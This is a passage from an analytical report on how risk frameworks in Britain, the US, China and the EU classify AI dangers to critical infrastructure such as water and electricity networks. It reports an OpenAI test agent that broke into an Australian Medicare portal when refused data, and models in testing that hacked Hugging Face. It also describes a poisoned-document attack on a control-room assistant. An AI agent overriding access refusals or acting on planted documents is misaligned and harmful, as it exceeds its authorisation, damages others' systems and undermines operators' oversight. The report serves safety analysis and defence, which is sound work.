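An incident in Australia in June 2026 is a good test case for the British definition of a threat. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, was running an internal test in which an AI agent researched public spending on medicine without the usual safeguards of the company's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. Early on 19 June the agent tried and failed to obtain non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme.

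According to OpenAI's later email to the Australian authorities, the agent found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of the internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or credentials, deleted anything or kept its access. Much of this account rests on OpenAI's own review, although government staff confirmed the vulnerability themselves.

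The portal held aggregate statistics on an old system, and Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact relatively minor. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, as saying that the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer" when the site refused it.

Nobody involved seems to have had malicious intent. OpenAI wanted to test a model, and its spokesperson said that the models "took actions we did not intend". The agent pursued a goal and got round an obstacle. That may amount to intent, but hardly malicious intent, because its goal was to answer a question about spending. By the strict wording of the annex, the break-in was therefore a risk and not a threat, even though a criminal could have used the same technique.

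The UK government's annex does allow for such events. Officials expected the unpredictability of AI systems to create risks they had not anticipated. They also wrote that generative AI lets almost anyone pose a threat "through malicious use, misuse or mishap". This contradicts their own definition, because a mishap has no malicious actor.

The definition matters because people who assess threats usually ask who would want to attack a target. A portal full of health statistics offers little to a thief or a spy, so an assessment that starts from motive would probably rank it low. The agent broke in because it needed statistics for its task. An agent asked to compare water quality between towns might have a similar reason to force its way into a water company's reporting server. If that server shares a network with the trip, the company has a safety problem that a list of likely attackers would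 not reveal. A security-informed Hazop handles this better, because the team starts with a change to the trip's settings and asks what could cause it, without having to decide whether the cause had intentions.

The warning also travelled slowly, which would matter a great deal at a plant with dangerous machinery. Information Age gives these dates:

- By 12 August, OpenAI's security team had documented the incident, after a review that covered billions of test and training runs.
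- On 10 September, the company emailed an address at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, that receives security tips from the public.
- On 11 September, almost 36 hours after the email arrived, staff noticed it in a daily check.
- On 15 September, they confirmed the vulnerability.
- Nine days after the email, the news reached the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator.

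That was about three months after the break-in. OpenAI was only partly responsible for the delay, because the government's own systems had failed to detect the intrusion. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the investigation would examine why.

Australian law raised the same difficulty about intent. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’ to reveal agents*, a task force was to consider whether anyone had committed an offence and whether the law was adequate for such AI. In November the government accepted all the recommendations of the resulting review. According to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, these include requiring AI companies to report misaligned behaviour as well as cyber incidents, and possible changes to criminal law for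 serious misconduct. A duty to report misaligned behaviour would not require proof that anyone meant harm.

### Looking back at the forecasts of 2023

The annex's best-known forecast is that generative AI was unlikely to fully automate computer hacking by 2025. Officials did not define full automation, and the deadline is not quite clear because the annex gives both 2025 and "the next 18 months", which ended in spring 2025.

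The forecast seems to have held on either reading, though only narrowly. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that attackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its model Claude to do an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the work in an espionage campaign. The campaign was highly but not fully automated, since people still chose the targets and made a few of the main decisions.

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked into Hugging Face, a digital repository of AI technology, during testing. The company described this as an "unprecedented cyber incident", according to *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026). The intrusion reached some internal datasets and credentials. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, wrote that it had all happened autonomously and that he saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part (The Philadelphia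 Inquirer, 2026). The Medicare agent had broken in a month earlier, without even being told to hack anything.

These cases show that an AI system can carry out a whole intrusion by itself against some real targets, but not that it can do so against a well-defended control system, which typically sits behind several barriers. Officials had also judged experiments in finding new vulnerabilities to be immature as of 2023. A utility that still relied on that judgement in 2026 would be badly out of date.

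How much credit the forecast deserves depends on the yardstick. One common measure, the Brier score, is the square of the gap between the stated probability and what happened, where an event that occurs counts as 1 and an event that does not counts as 0:

score = (probability − outcome)²

Lower scores are better. With 0.30 as the middle of the "unlikely" range, the forecast scores 0.09 if hacking was not fully automated by the deadline and 0.49 if it was. A guess of 50 per cent would score 0.25 in either case. Officials therefore did better than that guess, but a single forecast is weak evidence of their skill. A fair test would require many events that they called unlikely, to see whether roughly 30 per cent of them happened.

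Two of the broader forecasts also look sound, though they were rather easy to make. Officials thought it highly likely that governments would lack full insight into what private companies were doing, and the Australian government learned of the Medicare break-in only because OpenAI chose to disclose it. Officials also thought it highly likely that regulation would lag behind, and Australia does not plan to introduce its new law until 2027.

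The most important forecast for infrastructure, that physical risks would rise, is also the hardest to check because officials gave no starting level and no measure, such as the number of AI-related shutdowns a year. Almost any record of incidents would be consistent with that forecast. The government does not seem to have published its own review of how the 2023 forecasts turned out.

### AI in later British risk documents

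Britain's wider catalogues of national risk do not follow the annex's three domains. The UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in 2025, covers long-term problems that gradually weaken the economy, communities or national security. It lists 26 risks under seven themes: security, technology and cyber security, geopolitical, environmental, societal, biosecurity and economic. The technology and cyber security theme includes separate entries for the use and capability of AI, cyber threats, and the dominance of global technology companies. Disinformation comes under the societal theme, and reliance on global supply chains comes under the economic theme. A failure of AI in a power grid could involve several of these risks.

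The companion document, the National Risk Register, covers acute risks, meaning events severe enough to need an emergency response. It sorts them largely by what happens. The 2025 edition has one entry for the failure of the national electricity transmission system and another for a cyber-attack on electricity infrastructure. If an AI system blacked out the country by mistake, emergency planners would use the entry on transmission failure without having to settle whether the risk was digital or physical. But the register does not show how much AI adds to the chance of a blackout.

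The Chronic Risks Analysis gives more weight to interactions between risks than the annex does. It describes ordinary estimates of probability and impact as less effective for slow, systemic problems. It maps which chronic and acute risks are most likely to affect one another, and includes an exercise that helps organisations, including operators of critical infrastructure, do the same. A group picks several risks, perhaps at random, and writes short scenarios in which they combine. The group then follows one scenario from one year ahead to 20 years or more and looks for ways to reduce the damage. In the worked example, AI-designed ransomware increases the number of attacks while companies fail to find enough security staff.

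A water works could use this exercise to discover that its boundary assumption about electricity depends on a grid that is short of trained engineers. The exercise would produce a scenario and some proposals, but the works would still need evidence that its generator starts.

### What the classification is useful for

Ministers have little time to read long safety cases. A minister can learn from six pages with three headings that fraud and cyber-attacks need attention this year and that risks to infrastructure are likely to grow later. A list also helps people notice risks they have overlooked, as when an official who thinks of AI mainly as a source of false news sees weapons and water supplies on the same page.

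Headings also help to assign work, since departments and agencies already divide along similar lines. Janjeva and colleagues recommend that the National Cyber Security Centre and the Cabinet Office write guidance on the safe use of generative AI in government, that the Electoral Commission and the communications regulator draw up rules for political parties, and that the Home Office and counter-terrorism police commission research on terrorist use. Each of these bodies already has staff and contacts in its field.

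Ranking is useful because a government cannot treat every danger as equally urgent. But a ranking goes out of date when the technology or its use changes. The annex's forecasts stop at 2025, although its web page records an update in April of that year. The Chronic Risks Analysis is also a snapshot, and the government plans to replace it before the end of the present Parliament. An infrastructure operator that uses either document to set priorities needs to check the document's date and then find out whether its own plant now connects AI to something that officials assumed was separate.

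## How China, the United States and the European Union divide the same risks

China, the United States and the European Union (EU) each sort risks under their own headings. In the EU, a supplier's legal duties can depend on the heading, whereas a British official who puts a risk under the wrong heading of the 2023 annex breaks no law. A hypothetical example makes the three schemes easier to compare.

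A water company installs an AI system that monitors pressure, flow and chlorine at 300 points in a town's pipes. When the readings suggest a burst main or contamination, the system closes valves to isolate that part of the network, because staff might need an hour to find the problem. This is the protection function in the control loop described earlier, so a wrong output directly affects the pipes unless the company adds a second safeguard.

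If the system misses contamination, people drink the water. If it closes a valve for no reason, a hospital may lose its supply and firefighters may find the hydrants dry. Closing a valve can also burst a pipe, because suddenly stopping the water in a long main causes a surge that engineers call water hammer. For a fast closure,

pressure rise = density × speed of the pressure wave × change in the water's speed

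Water has a density of 1,000 kilograms per cubic metre, and a pressure wave might travel through an iron main at about 1,000 metres per second. At that speed, stopping a flow of 1 metre per second raises the pressure by 1 million pascals, or 10 bar, which may be more than twice the main's normal pressure. In a main 2 kilometres long, any closure faster than 4 seconds produces this full rise, because the wave takes 4 seconds to reach the far end and return. The AI system could therefore detect a leak correctly and still cause a burst by closing the valve in 3 seconds.

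### China: from kinds of effect to machines that act

China's National Technical Committee 260 (TC260), which writes cybersecurity standards, published its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) on 9 September 2024. The framework separates inherent risks, which lie in the model, its data or the surrounding system, from risks that arise when people apply AI. It sorts the application risks into cyberspace, real-world, cognitive and ethical risks. In a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024), the cyberspace risks include cyberattacks, leaks, and flaws that spread when developers reuse a model. The real-world risks include crime, the misuse of goods with both civilian and military uses, and "traditional economic and social security risks".

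The cyberspace, real-world and cognitive classes roughly match the British digital, physical and political domains. The class of inherent risks has no British counterpart. It is useful for the valve system because an engineer could record the cause, a defect in the model, as an inherent risk and the effect, a wrongly closed valve, as a real-world risk. But the classes don't show how the defect leads to the closed valve, which the engineer has to explain in an assurance case.

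Version 2.0 followed in September 2025. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) say it shows growing concern about the abuse of open-source models and loss of control over AI. TC260 also added indirect risks from the use of AI. According to China Daily (2025), these include emotional dependence on human-like products and upheaval in employment, childbirth and education. A researcher quoted in the article said the new section extended safety governance to social structures, scientific activity and humanity's long-term survival. These additions matter more for the social effects of AI than for its effects on physical equipment such as valves.

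Version 3.0 is more directly relevant to infrastructure. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that TC260 released it on 14 September 2026, after working with research institutes and companies under the guidance of China's internet regulator. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) keeps inherent, application and secondary risks as its three main classes. In the preface, the committee warns that AI's closer connection to the real world lets safety risks spread from cyberspace to the physical world.

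TC260 also changed the classes to reflect this. AI agents and embodied AI now have separate entries among the application risks, according to *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a commentary on the South Korean news site OhmyNews. The valve system arguably belongs in both entries, since it acts by itself and moves physical equipment. These entries describe what a system does, so an analyst can classify the valve system without first deciding whether its risk is digital or physical.

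The new edition includes a risk-management framework for agents. OhmyNews reports that under this framework each agent should have its own identity and only the permissions it needs, a person should approve high-risk operations, and the organisation should withdraw an agent's credentials when it retires the agent. Requiring human approval is awkward for a burst main, because a ten-minute wait to approve a closure removes much of the benefit. The water company could let the system close minor valves by itself but require approval before it cuts off the hospital's water.

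None of this is law, but TC260 expects to turn the framework into national standards, then into rules for each industry and finally into company practice, where organisations would grade their risks on five levels. *网信产业动态周报* (2026), a newsletter from a Chinese centre for the security of industrial control systems (工业控制系统信息安全技术国家工程研究中心), reports that in July 2026 the standards administration approved work on a mandatory safety standard for agent applications. That month the government's planning commission also promised to speed up a general AI law.

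TC260 gives separate guidance to those who develop, deploy, operate and use AI, but it does not seem to make any of them responsible for arguing that their combined work leaves a water network safe.

### The United States: sorting by cause

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) announced guidelines for infrastructure operators on 29 April 2024, in response to President Biden's executive order on AI of the previous October (SC Media carries the statement). The classes came from practical work. Industrial Cyber's *US DHS delivers safety and security guidelines to secure critical infrastructure* explains that agencies responsible for 16 sectors had completed risk assessments in January 2024, and that CISA analysed them together. It found three types of risk, which SecurityWeek quotes in full:

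- **Attacks using AI.** Someone uses AI to plan, improve or scale up a physical attack or a cyber-attack on infrastructure.
- **Attacks targeting AI systems.** Someone attacks an AI system that supports infrastructure.
- **Failures in AI design and implementation.** Flaws in how people plan, build or run an AI tool cause malfunctions or other unintended consequences that affect infrastructure.

The closure of a single water valve could fall under any of the three American categories. An intruder might use a language model to find a weakness in the valve's controller, or send the valve system false pressure readings. Or the developers might have trained the system on data from mild winters, so that it mistakes the effects of a hard frost for a burst pipe. The town loses its water in all three cases, but the first calls for patching the controller, the second for protecting the sensors, and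 the third for better training data. The American division is therefore more useful than the British one to a company deciding how to prevent a failure.

It is less useful during a failure, when the cause may be unknown, as it was after the first shutdown at the Saudi plant. A water company with separate procedures for attacks and faults could choose the wrong one. It needs a common first response that works whatever the cause, such as sending someone to open the valve by hand.

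The phrase "other unintended consequences" in the third class covers the Medicare break-in better than the British definition of a threat does. It still fits imperfectly, because operators will naturally read the class as describing their own AI tools, and the fault lay in another company's test.

DHS's *Mitigating AI Risk* adopts NIST's definition of safety, under which a system must not lead to a state that endangers life, health, property or the environment. Such a state is close to what engineers call a hazard. The document also advises operators to consider their own circumstances, because AI risks to infrastructure depend heavily on context. Its recommended steps follow NIST's four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. For the valve system, the company would put someone in charge, describe how and where it uses the system, test it, and reduce the risks it found. An assurance case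 could include the results, but the four functions are not themselves an argument that the system is safe enough.

The guidelines' current status is uncertain. Security Affairs traces the analysis behind them to section 4.3 of Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Revoking the order did not automatically cancel the guidelines, which were always voluntary, and DHS does not seem to have formally withdrawn or updated them. Policy has since shifted towards the most capable models. Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026) describes an executive order of 2 June 2026 that set up a voluntary framework for assessing these models' cyber capabilities. An American water company can still use the three classes as a checklist, but the joint guidance of December 2025 is a better source on connecting AI to valves.

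### The European Union: one operator, two directives

EU law also divides the risks to infrastructure by cause. Directive (EU) 2022/2555, known as NIS2, covers cybersecurity. Directive (EU) 2022/2557, the Critical Entities Resilience (CER) directive, covers other dangers to essential services, including natural disasters, accidents, sabotage and terrorism. A water company would look to NIS2 if an intruder changed its valve settings over the network, and to the CER directive if the intruder cut a valve's power cable.

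Lawmakers adopted the two directives together and linked them. An operator that a member state identifies as critical under the CER directive automatically counts as "essential" under NIS2, whatever its size. Member states must coordinate the two regimes, and the authorities must exchange information about cyber and non-cyber risks. NIS2 also requires an "all-hazards" approach that covers the physical surroundings of computer systems, including risks such as a flooded server room.

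The CER directive comes closest to dealing with boundary assumptions. It requires critical operators to assess how far they depend on other sectors and how far those sectors depend on them. The water company would have to record that its valves need electricity and that the hospital needs its water. The grid company, if it is also critical, would have to assess how far the water company depends on its electricity. Neither company has to show that the two assessments agree, so each could still assume that the other has a generator.

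Reporting is harder to divide. As adopted in 2022, both directives require a first warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a serious incident, but a company that finds a valve closed may not know by then whether an intruder or a broken sensor caused it. Where the two authorities are separate, it would be sensible to alert both and settle the legal basis later.

### When is an AI system a safety component?

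The EU's AI Act adds duties for suppliers and users of "high-risk" AI. This includes AI systems intended as "safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure", road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. These systems are high-risk because a failure may endanger life and health on a large scale and disrupt ordinary social and economic life, according to the recital quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 55*. The recital excludes components "intended to be used solely for cybersecurity purposes".

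In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, often called the AI Omnibus, changed the definition of a safety component. A component qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to people's health and safety or to property, or if its "failure or malfunctioning" endangers people's health and safety or property. A system used solely for non-safety aspects of optimisation, convenience or efficiency does not qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

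The European Commission, the EU's executive, published draft guidance on 19 May, two months before that change, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) sets two further conditions. The system must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure, and its user must be an operator that a member state has identified as critical under the CER directive. The draft lists several protective functions that count, including triggering an action such as a safe stop when a dangerous condition occurs. The valve system fits that description well.

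Small changes to the system can alter the result.

| Version of the system | Probable class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Closes valves when it detects a burst or contamination | High-risk | It acts directly to limit physical harm |
| Raises an alarm and leaves the valves to staff | Unclear | The Commission puts similar systems for power grids on both sides of the line |
| Only looks for intruders in the control network | Not high-risk | Its sole purpose is cybersecurity |
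| Looks for intruders and closes valves when it finds one | Probably high-risk | Cybersecurity is no longer its sole purpose |
| Forecasts demand to save pumping costs | Not high-risk, unless its failure would endanger people | Its purpose is efficiency |
| Closes valves at a company that no member state has identified as critical | Not high-risk under the infrastructure rule | The operator does not qualify |

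The second row is unclear because the European Commission's examples are hard to reconcile. Its online list, *Critical Infrastructure*, classifies a system that detects anomalies in grid data as high-risk if it supports decisions about shutdowns, but not if it flags them for a human operator to check. Yet the draft guidance says that human involvement does not affect whether a system's purpose is on the high-risk list. The Commission also excludes a system that warns of power cuts from the high-risk category, partly because a false warning does not cause a power cut. It does not discuss what happens if staff come to rely on the warnings and the system misses a real fault.

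In the EU, cameras, radar and drones that use AI to guard a site's perimeter count as high-risk because they protect the physical infrastructure, but an AI monitor that detects intruders in the site's computer network does not. At the water company, both kinds of intruder might want to close the same valve. Excluding the monitor makes some sense because it avoids duplicating NIS2, which already covers network security. But if a safety case for the valve system relied on the monitor to stop an attacker, it would need evidence from the monitor.

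Whether a system is classified as high-risk can depend on the safety argument that the classification is meant to prompt. The European Commission advises suppliers to consider whether a backup could prevent the harm. The chlorine adviser has a backup, the trip, so its supplier might conclude that the adviser is not high-risk. The shared test kit could make that conclusion wrong. The supplier would need something like a safety case to discover this, but might never write one because it had already classified the adviser as not high-risk.

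The condition about critical operators links the AI Act to the CER directive, so lawmakers do not have to keep two lists of important infrastructure. But if many small water companies bought the same valve system and no member state had identified any of them as critical, the infrastructure rule would not apply to any of them, even though they would all be exposed to the same faulty update. Suppliers may also not know whether a customer is critical, because operators can keep their status confidential. The Commission suggests that suppliers meet the high-risk rules anyway, or that customers require this in their contracts.

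The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are not binding, and they state that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority. The Act's amended definition looks broader than the draft's because it includes components whose failure endangers people, while the draft concentrates on direct physical protection. A cautious supplier would follow the Act's wording where the two differ.

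### Dates and duties

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The new date is 2 December 2027 for systems on the high-risk list, including those for infrastructure, and 2 August 2028 for AI used as a safety component in products, such as lifts, covered by certain other EU laws.

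If a supplier puts a system on the market before the deadline, the rules apply only after a significant change to its design. According to a recital, this also covers later units of the same type and model. The supplier could therefore sell the water company an unchanged valve system in 2029 that it first sold in 2027, without meeting the new requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed. The Omnibus does not specify whether retraining the model on another town's data would count as a significant change.

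Once the rules apply, the supplier has to manage the system's risks, use suitable data, provide for human oversight and cybersecurity, run a quality-management system, and monitor the product after sale. It also has to prepare technical documentation that demonstrates compliance. This is the part of the Act most like an assurance case, because the supplier has to connect its evidence to stated requirements. However, the top claim is that the AI system complies with the Act, not that a particular town's network is safe.

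No outside assessor has to check that claim. Among the systems on the high-risk list, only biometric ones currently involve independent assessors, which the Act calls notified bodies, so the supplier of the valve system would assess its own product. A national authority would supervise infrastructure systems rather than the EU's AI Office, which should at least put the regulator closer to the infrastructure.

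Lawmakers tried to prevent suppliers and customers from doing the same work twice. If the valve system meets the essential requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, it can count as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. Component suppliers must agree in writing to give the system's supplier the information it needs. The European Commission also wants to stop suppliers from avoiding the rules by splitting a system up. If one company sold the anomaly detector and another sold the software that closes the valves, officials would assess them together if their combined purpose was high-risk.

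### Who has to argue for the whole network?

The European rules go further than the Chinese or US schemes in assigning work to named parties. For a valve system at a critical water company, they divide the main questions among those parties as follows.

| Question | Who has to answer it |
|---|---|
| Does the system detect bursts and contamination reliably? | The supplier, under the AI Act |
| Can an intruder close the valves? | The water company, under NIS2, and the supplier, under the AI Act or the Cyber Resilience Act |
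| What happens in a flood or a power cut? | The water company, under the CER directive |
| Will a fast closure burst the main? | The supplier, if it foresees the risk; the company knows the pipes |
| Do the same streets lose water every time? | Nobody by name |
| Do all the answers fit together? | Nobody by name |

No one is responsible for answering the question about streets, partly because of an exemption in the AI Act. The Act requires some users of high-risk AI to assess its effects on fundamental rights, but it exempts infrastructure systems. Habli and colleagues would address the question in the safety case, since a poor district with old, leaky pipes might trigger the system far more often than a rich one.

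The EU's drinking-water law requires suppliers to assess risks across their supply systems, which helps with contamination. But it focuses mainly on water quality, so a dry hydrant or a burst main could still receive little attention. None of these laws requires the company to present a single safety argument to a regulator before the valves go into operation. British gas companies have had to do this for their networks since 1996.

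The company could write such an argument voluntarily, and most of the evidence would already exist. The supplier's test results would support a claim about detection, the NIS2 measures would support one about intruders, and the CER assessment would support one about electricity. To support the claim about water hammer, the company would have to combine the supplier's valve closing time with its own pipe lengths. Someone would need to read both documents to see, for example, that a valve set to close in 3 seconds is dangerous on a 2-kilometre main.

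## A language-model assistant in an electricity control room

Comparing a supplier's manual with a company's own records is slow, and some engineers hope to give the task to language models. *SoK*, a review by researchers at Australia's science agency CSIRO, considers what could happen if one of the documents were false. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) illustrate their method with a hypothetical scenario in the control room of a transmission operator, the company that runs a region's high-voltage grid.

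### From a false document to an overloaded line

The operator in the scenario buys an assistant that helps staff sort incidents, plan maintenance and make operational decisions. When they ask a question, it searches engineering manuals, incident tickets, notes on the grid's layout, vendor notices and internal procedures. A language model then writes an answer from the retrieved passages.

An attacker corrupts something upstream, such as one of those sources or a model update. Later, during a disturbance, the assistant recommends a switching action (opening or closing the circuit breakers that connect power lines) that is unsafe but resembles normal procedure. The person on duty, who is short of time, tired of alarms and missing some of the facts, accepts the recommendation.

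An example with invented figures shows how this could do harm. Three identical lines carry 900 megawatts to a city, 300 each, and each can safely carry 400. An alarm suggests a faulty breaker on one line, so the operator asks whether to disconnect it. The other two lines would then carry 450 megawatts each, above the safe limit. But a falsified vendor notice gives the limit as 500, so the assistant recommends going ahead. The two lines overheat. If automatic protection disconnects one of them, the last line has to carry all 900 megawatts and soon disconnects too.

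Every breaker in this example works correctly. Similarly, in Thapa and colleagues' scenario, the action may not compromise any single component but puts more stress on neighbouring systems. Other software may also reuse the false information. If the maintenance planner and the assistant both give the limit as 500, staff may take this as confirmation, although both figures come from the same notice.

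An outdated manual could mislead the assistant in the same way, even without an attacker. The review includes safety failures only where they overlap with security, so it covers this possibility less. A safety case for the assistant would need to cover both attacks and outdated manuals.

### Five dimensions and the trouble with labels

Thapa and colleagues analyse such events along five dimensions. They stress that several can apply at once, so the five are not steps in a fixed order.

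| Dimension | What it concerns | In the control room |
|---|---|---|
| Capability emergence | New abilities that AI gives to attackers and defenders | A model helps the attacker write a convincing notice |
| Infiltration pathways | Ways in through data, models and suppliers | The false notice enters the assistant's library |
| Cross-system propagation | How a failure spreads to other systems | The overload moves from line to line, and the planner reuses the false limit |
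| Control authority | Who really determines the outcome | The operator has the final say but approves what the assistant proposes |
| Response capacity | Whether the organisation can detect, contain and recover from the failure | Nobody knows whether the operator or the vendor should withdraw the notice |

Classifying by attack type would split this event into data poisoning, supply-chain compromise, prompt injection, misuse of the model and deception of the operator. Classifying by lifecycle stage would split it into data checks before deployment, integration during deployment and monitoring afterwards. Thapa and colleagues accept that these labels are useful, but argue that they don't explain why the event becomes dangerous to the whole grid. In the example, the operator had no time to check the false notice, and the other lines had too little spare capacity to absorb the resulting mistake.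 The city would have kept its power if the grid had had an extra line or the operator had had ten quiet minutes to check the notice.

The American guidelines of 2024 are similarly hard to apply to this scenario because they separate attacks that use AI from attacks that target it, and an attacker who uses one model to deceive another does both.

This argument is persuasive about what labels leave out, but the five dimensions are also headings, and an analyst could write something sensible under each without explaining how one leads to the next. Thapa and colleagues also do not test whether teams that use the dimensions find hazards that other teams miss. Labels still have some practical value, since "supply-chain compromise" at least prompts the security staff to ask who else received the notice.

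### What 226 sources can and cannot show

For their review, Thapa and colleagues searched academic databases, conference papers, and government and industry reports from January 2015 to January 2026. They screened 250 records and kept 226. They examined each source against fifty questions, ten for each dimension, and then merged the questions into 21 categories.

Of the 226 sources, 157 address capability emergence, 65 infiltration, 40 control authority, 35 response capacity and only 23 propagation, with some sources counted under several dimensions. These counts measure how much has been written, and Thapa and colleagues warn against reading them as the frequency or importance of incidents. Researchers can test in a laboratory whether a model writes convincing phishing emails, but they cannot deliberately black out two neighbouring grids to study how a failure spreads.

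About nine in ten records were kept, which suggests that much of the selection happened before the count began. Sorting sources into predefined dimensions also involves judgement, and Thapa and colleagues admit that their framework may have favoured evidence that fitted it. The first half of the scenario, in which a corrupted source misleads a model, therefore has more research behind it than the second half, in which the error spreads through the grid. On the second half, Thapa and colleagues write only that AI "plausibly" adds new connections between systems.

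### What control rooms were using in 2026

Most of the uses grid companies have publicly described are more modest than the assistant in the scenario. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, reports that AI helps utilities forecast demand and decide which equipment to maintain first. Uneven results and results that nobody can audit are holding back wider use. One expert told her that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, or why. Such a utility could not trace a bad recommendation back to a false notice.

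California's grid operator, CAISO, has come closer to the scenario. *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, by its technology chief, Abdul-Rahman, and a senior adviser, Gopinathan, describes a pilot that uses large language models to help coordinate planned maintenance requests. The system divides the job among several AI agents, according to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot*. One extracts keywords from outage reports that engineers otherwise read themselves. The developers test each agent separately, then run the agents in parallel before adding them step by step to the operator's software. CAISO's *California ISO 2025 Year in Review* still describes the project as a pilot.

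Staff have more time to check an assistant's maintenance plan than its advice on live switching, so planning looks safer. But the plan also determines which lines are out of service together, and a mistake in it could go unnoticed until a hot afternoon when the grid needs one of those lines.

Other tools for grid operators are still prototypes or laboratory projects. NLR, an American government energy laboratory, presents a prototype called eGridGPT in its slides *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025). It combines language models with grid simulations and is intended partly to help with floods of 1,000 alarms an hour. Pacific Northwest, another government laboratory, will test AI tools with Amazon Web Services in its own control centre, according to AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads*. PJM, which runs a large grid in the eastern United States,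 devoted its first annual innovation summit, in October 2026, to AI (Khan, 2026, in *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*).

Process plants may be further ahead. Express Computer's *Honeywell launches AI-powered Experion Operations Assistant to enhance industrial control room decision-making* reports that Chevron and TotalEnergies tried the product in live operation before its commercial launch. In those trials it predicted alarms 5 to 10 minutes in advance. With that much warning, operators could prevent some problems, provided that false predictions are rare.

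In July 2026, Takepoint Research published a survey on AI in operational technology (OT), sponsored by Nozomi Networks, BlastWave and the trade publication Industrial Cyber. The announcement of the results (Nozomi Networks, 2026) reports that 87.7 per cent of respondents were using, evaluating, piloting or planning AI for OT cybersecurity. Only 7.9 per cent had deployed it for several security functions, and 5 per cent had AI agents in production. The announcement gives no sample size, two of the three sponsors sell security products, and the questions were about cybersecurity, not advice to control-room staff.

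In the survey, only 11.9 per cent of respondents had a formal, reviewed map of the AI decisions that could directly change a physical process, a safety system or the plant's ability to keep running. An assurance case has to start with such a map. Robert Lee (2026), in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, writes that some early adopters are already moving AI into the control loop, and that others are exploring AI agents for battery, solar and wind farms. Lee heads Dragos, which sells OT monitoring, so he has a commercial interest in the warning.

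### A barrier between the model and the grid

A prototype from Greece shows how engineers might limit what a control-room assistant can do. Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026), in *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, tested theirs on a digital twin of the Greek transmission network, not on the live grid. The language model chooses which analysis to run, and conventional software does the calculation. A separate layer of software enforces four rules:

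- The model can use only approved tools.
- It must stop after a fixed number of steps.
- It cannot take any action that changes something without the operator's approval.
- Every number in an answer must come from the conventional software.

The team tested four language models in 1,416 runs, some of which contained hostile requests or false measurements, and no run violated the rules. By the rule of thumb for failure-free trials, this supports a claim of at most one violation in about 470 similar runs. It is weaker evidence about a determined attacker, who would look for an input the team had not tried. When the team removed the layer, the main model acted without waiting for approval in all 45 runs that required it, and the conventional software supported the numbers in only 39.2 per cent of the model's answers.

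In the scenario, the layer would help if the limit of 400 megawatts came from the operator's own network model, because the assistant could not replace it with a figure from a notice. If somebody had entered the false limit of 500 megawatts in the network model, the layer would display that instead. Mylonas and colleagues acknowledge that a calculation that always gives the same output for the same input does not make the input certain. Their third rule ensures that the assistant asks the operator for approval, but not that the operator refuses a bad proposal.

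### Why operators accept bad advice

People who work with automated advice sometimes rely on it too much, which psychologists call automation bias. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. The computer was highly reliable but not perfect. People who had its help did worse at monitoring than people who worked without it, because they missed events that it failed to report. They also followed wrong recommendations that contradicted their training and fully reliable instruments.

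The experiment makes the last step of the scenario believable, but it cannot show how often a trained grid operator would accept a bad recommendation from a language model. Thapa and colleagues expect language models to make the problem worse because their output is persuasive, but they cite a conceptual paper and another review for this, not control-room experiments. Language models could also reduce the problem, since an assistant that shows its sources gives a careful operator something to check.

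Operators have reasons other than laziness to rely on the assistant. Suppose it makes 40 recommendations in a 12-hour shift and each takes five minutes to check properly. Checking them all would take 3 hours and 20 minutes. If 999 in 1,000 are right, an operator who checks every one will go weeks without finding a mistake. A rule that requires people to check every recommendation is therefore likely to fail, and requiring a full check only before actions that are hard to reverse has a better chance of working.

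A safety case that reports only the average improvement in normal conditions can hide the risk from an attack. Suppose that operators working alone make 10 unsafe choices in 1,000 decisions. With an assistant that is wrong in 4 of 1,000 decisions, operators reject three-quarters of its errors, so only 1 unsafe choice remains. Then an attacker corrupts one of the assistant's sources, and it is wrong in 100 of 1,000. If operators still reject three-quarters of its errors, 25 unsafe choices remain, 2.5 times as many as without the assistant.

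The joint guidance of December 2025 advises against using language models to make safety decisions. A grid company can test whether its staff still make those decisions themselves by planting errors in the assistant's advice during simulator exercises and counting how many each shift rejects.

### Five claims for the assistant

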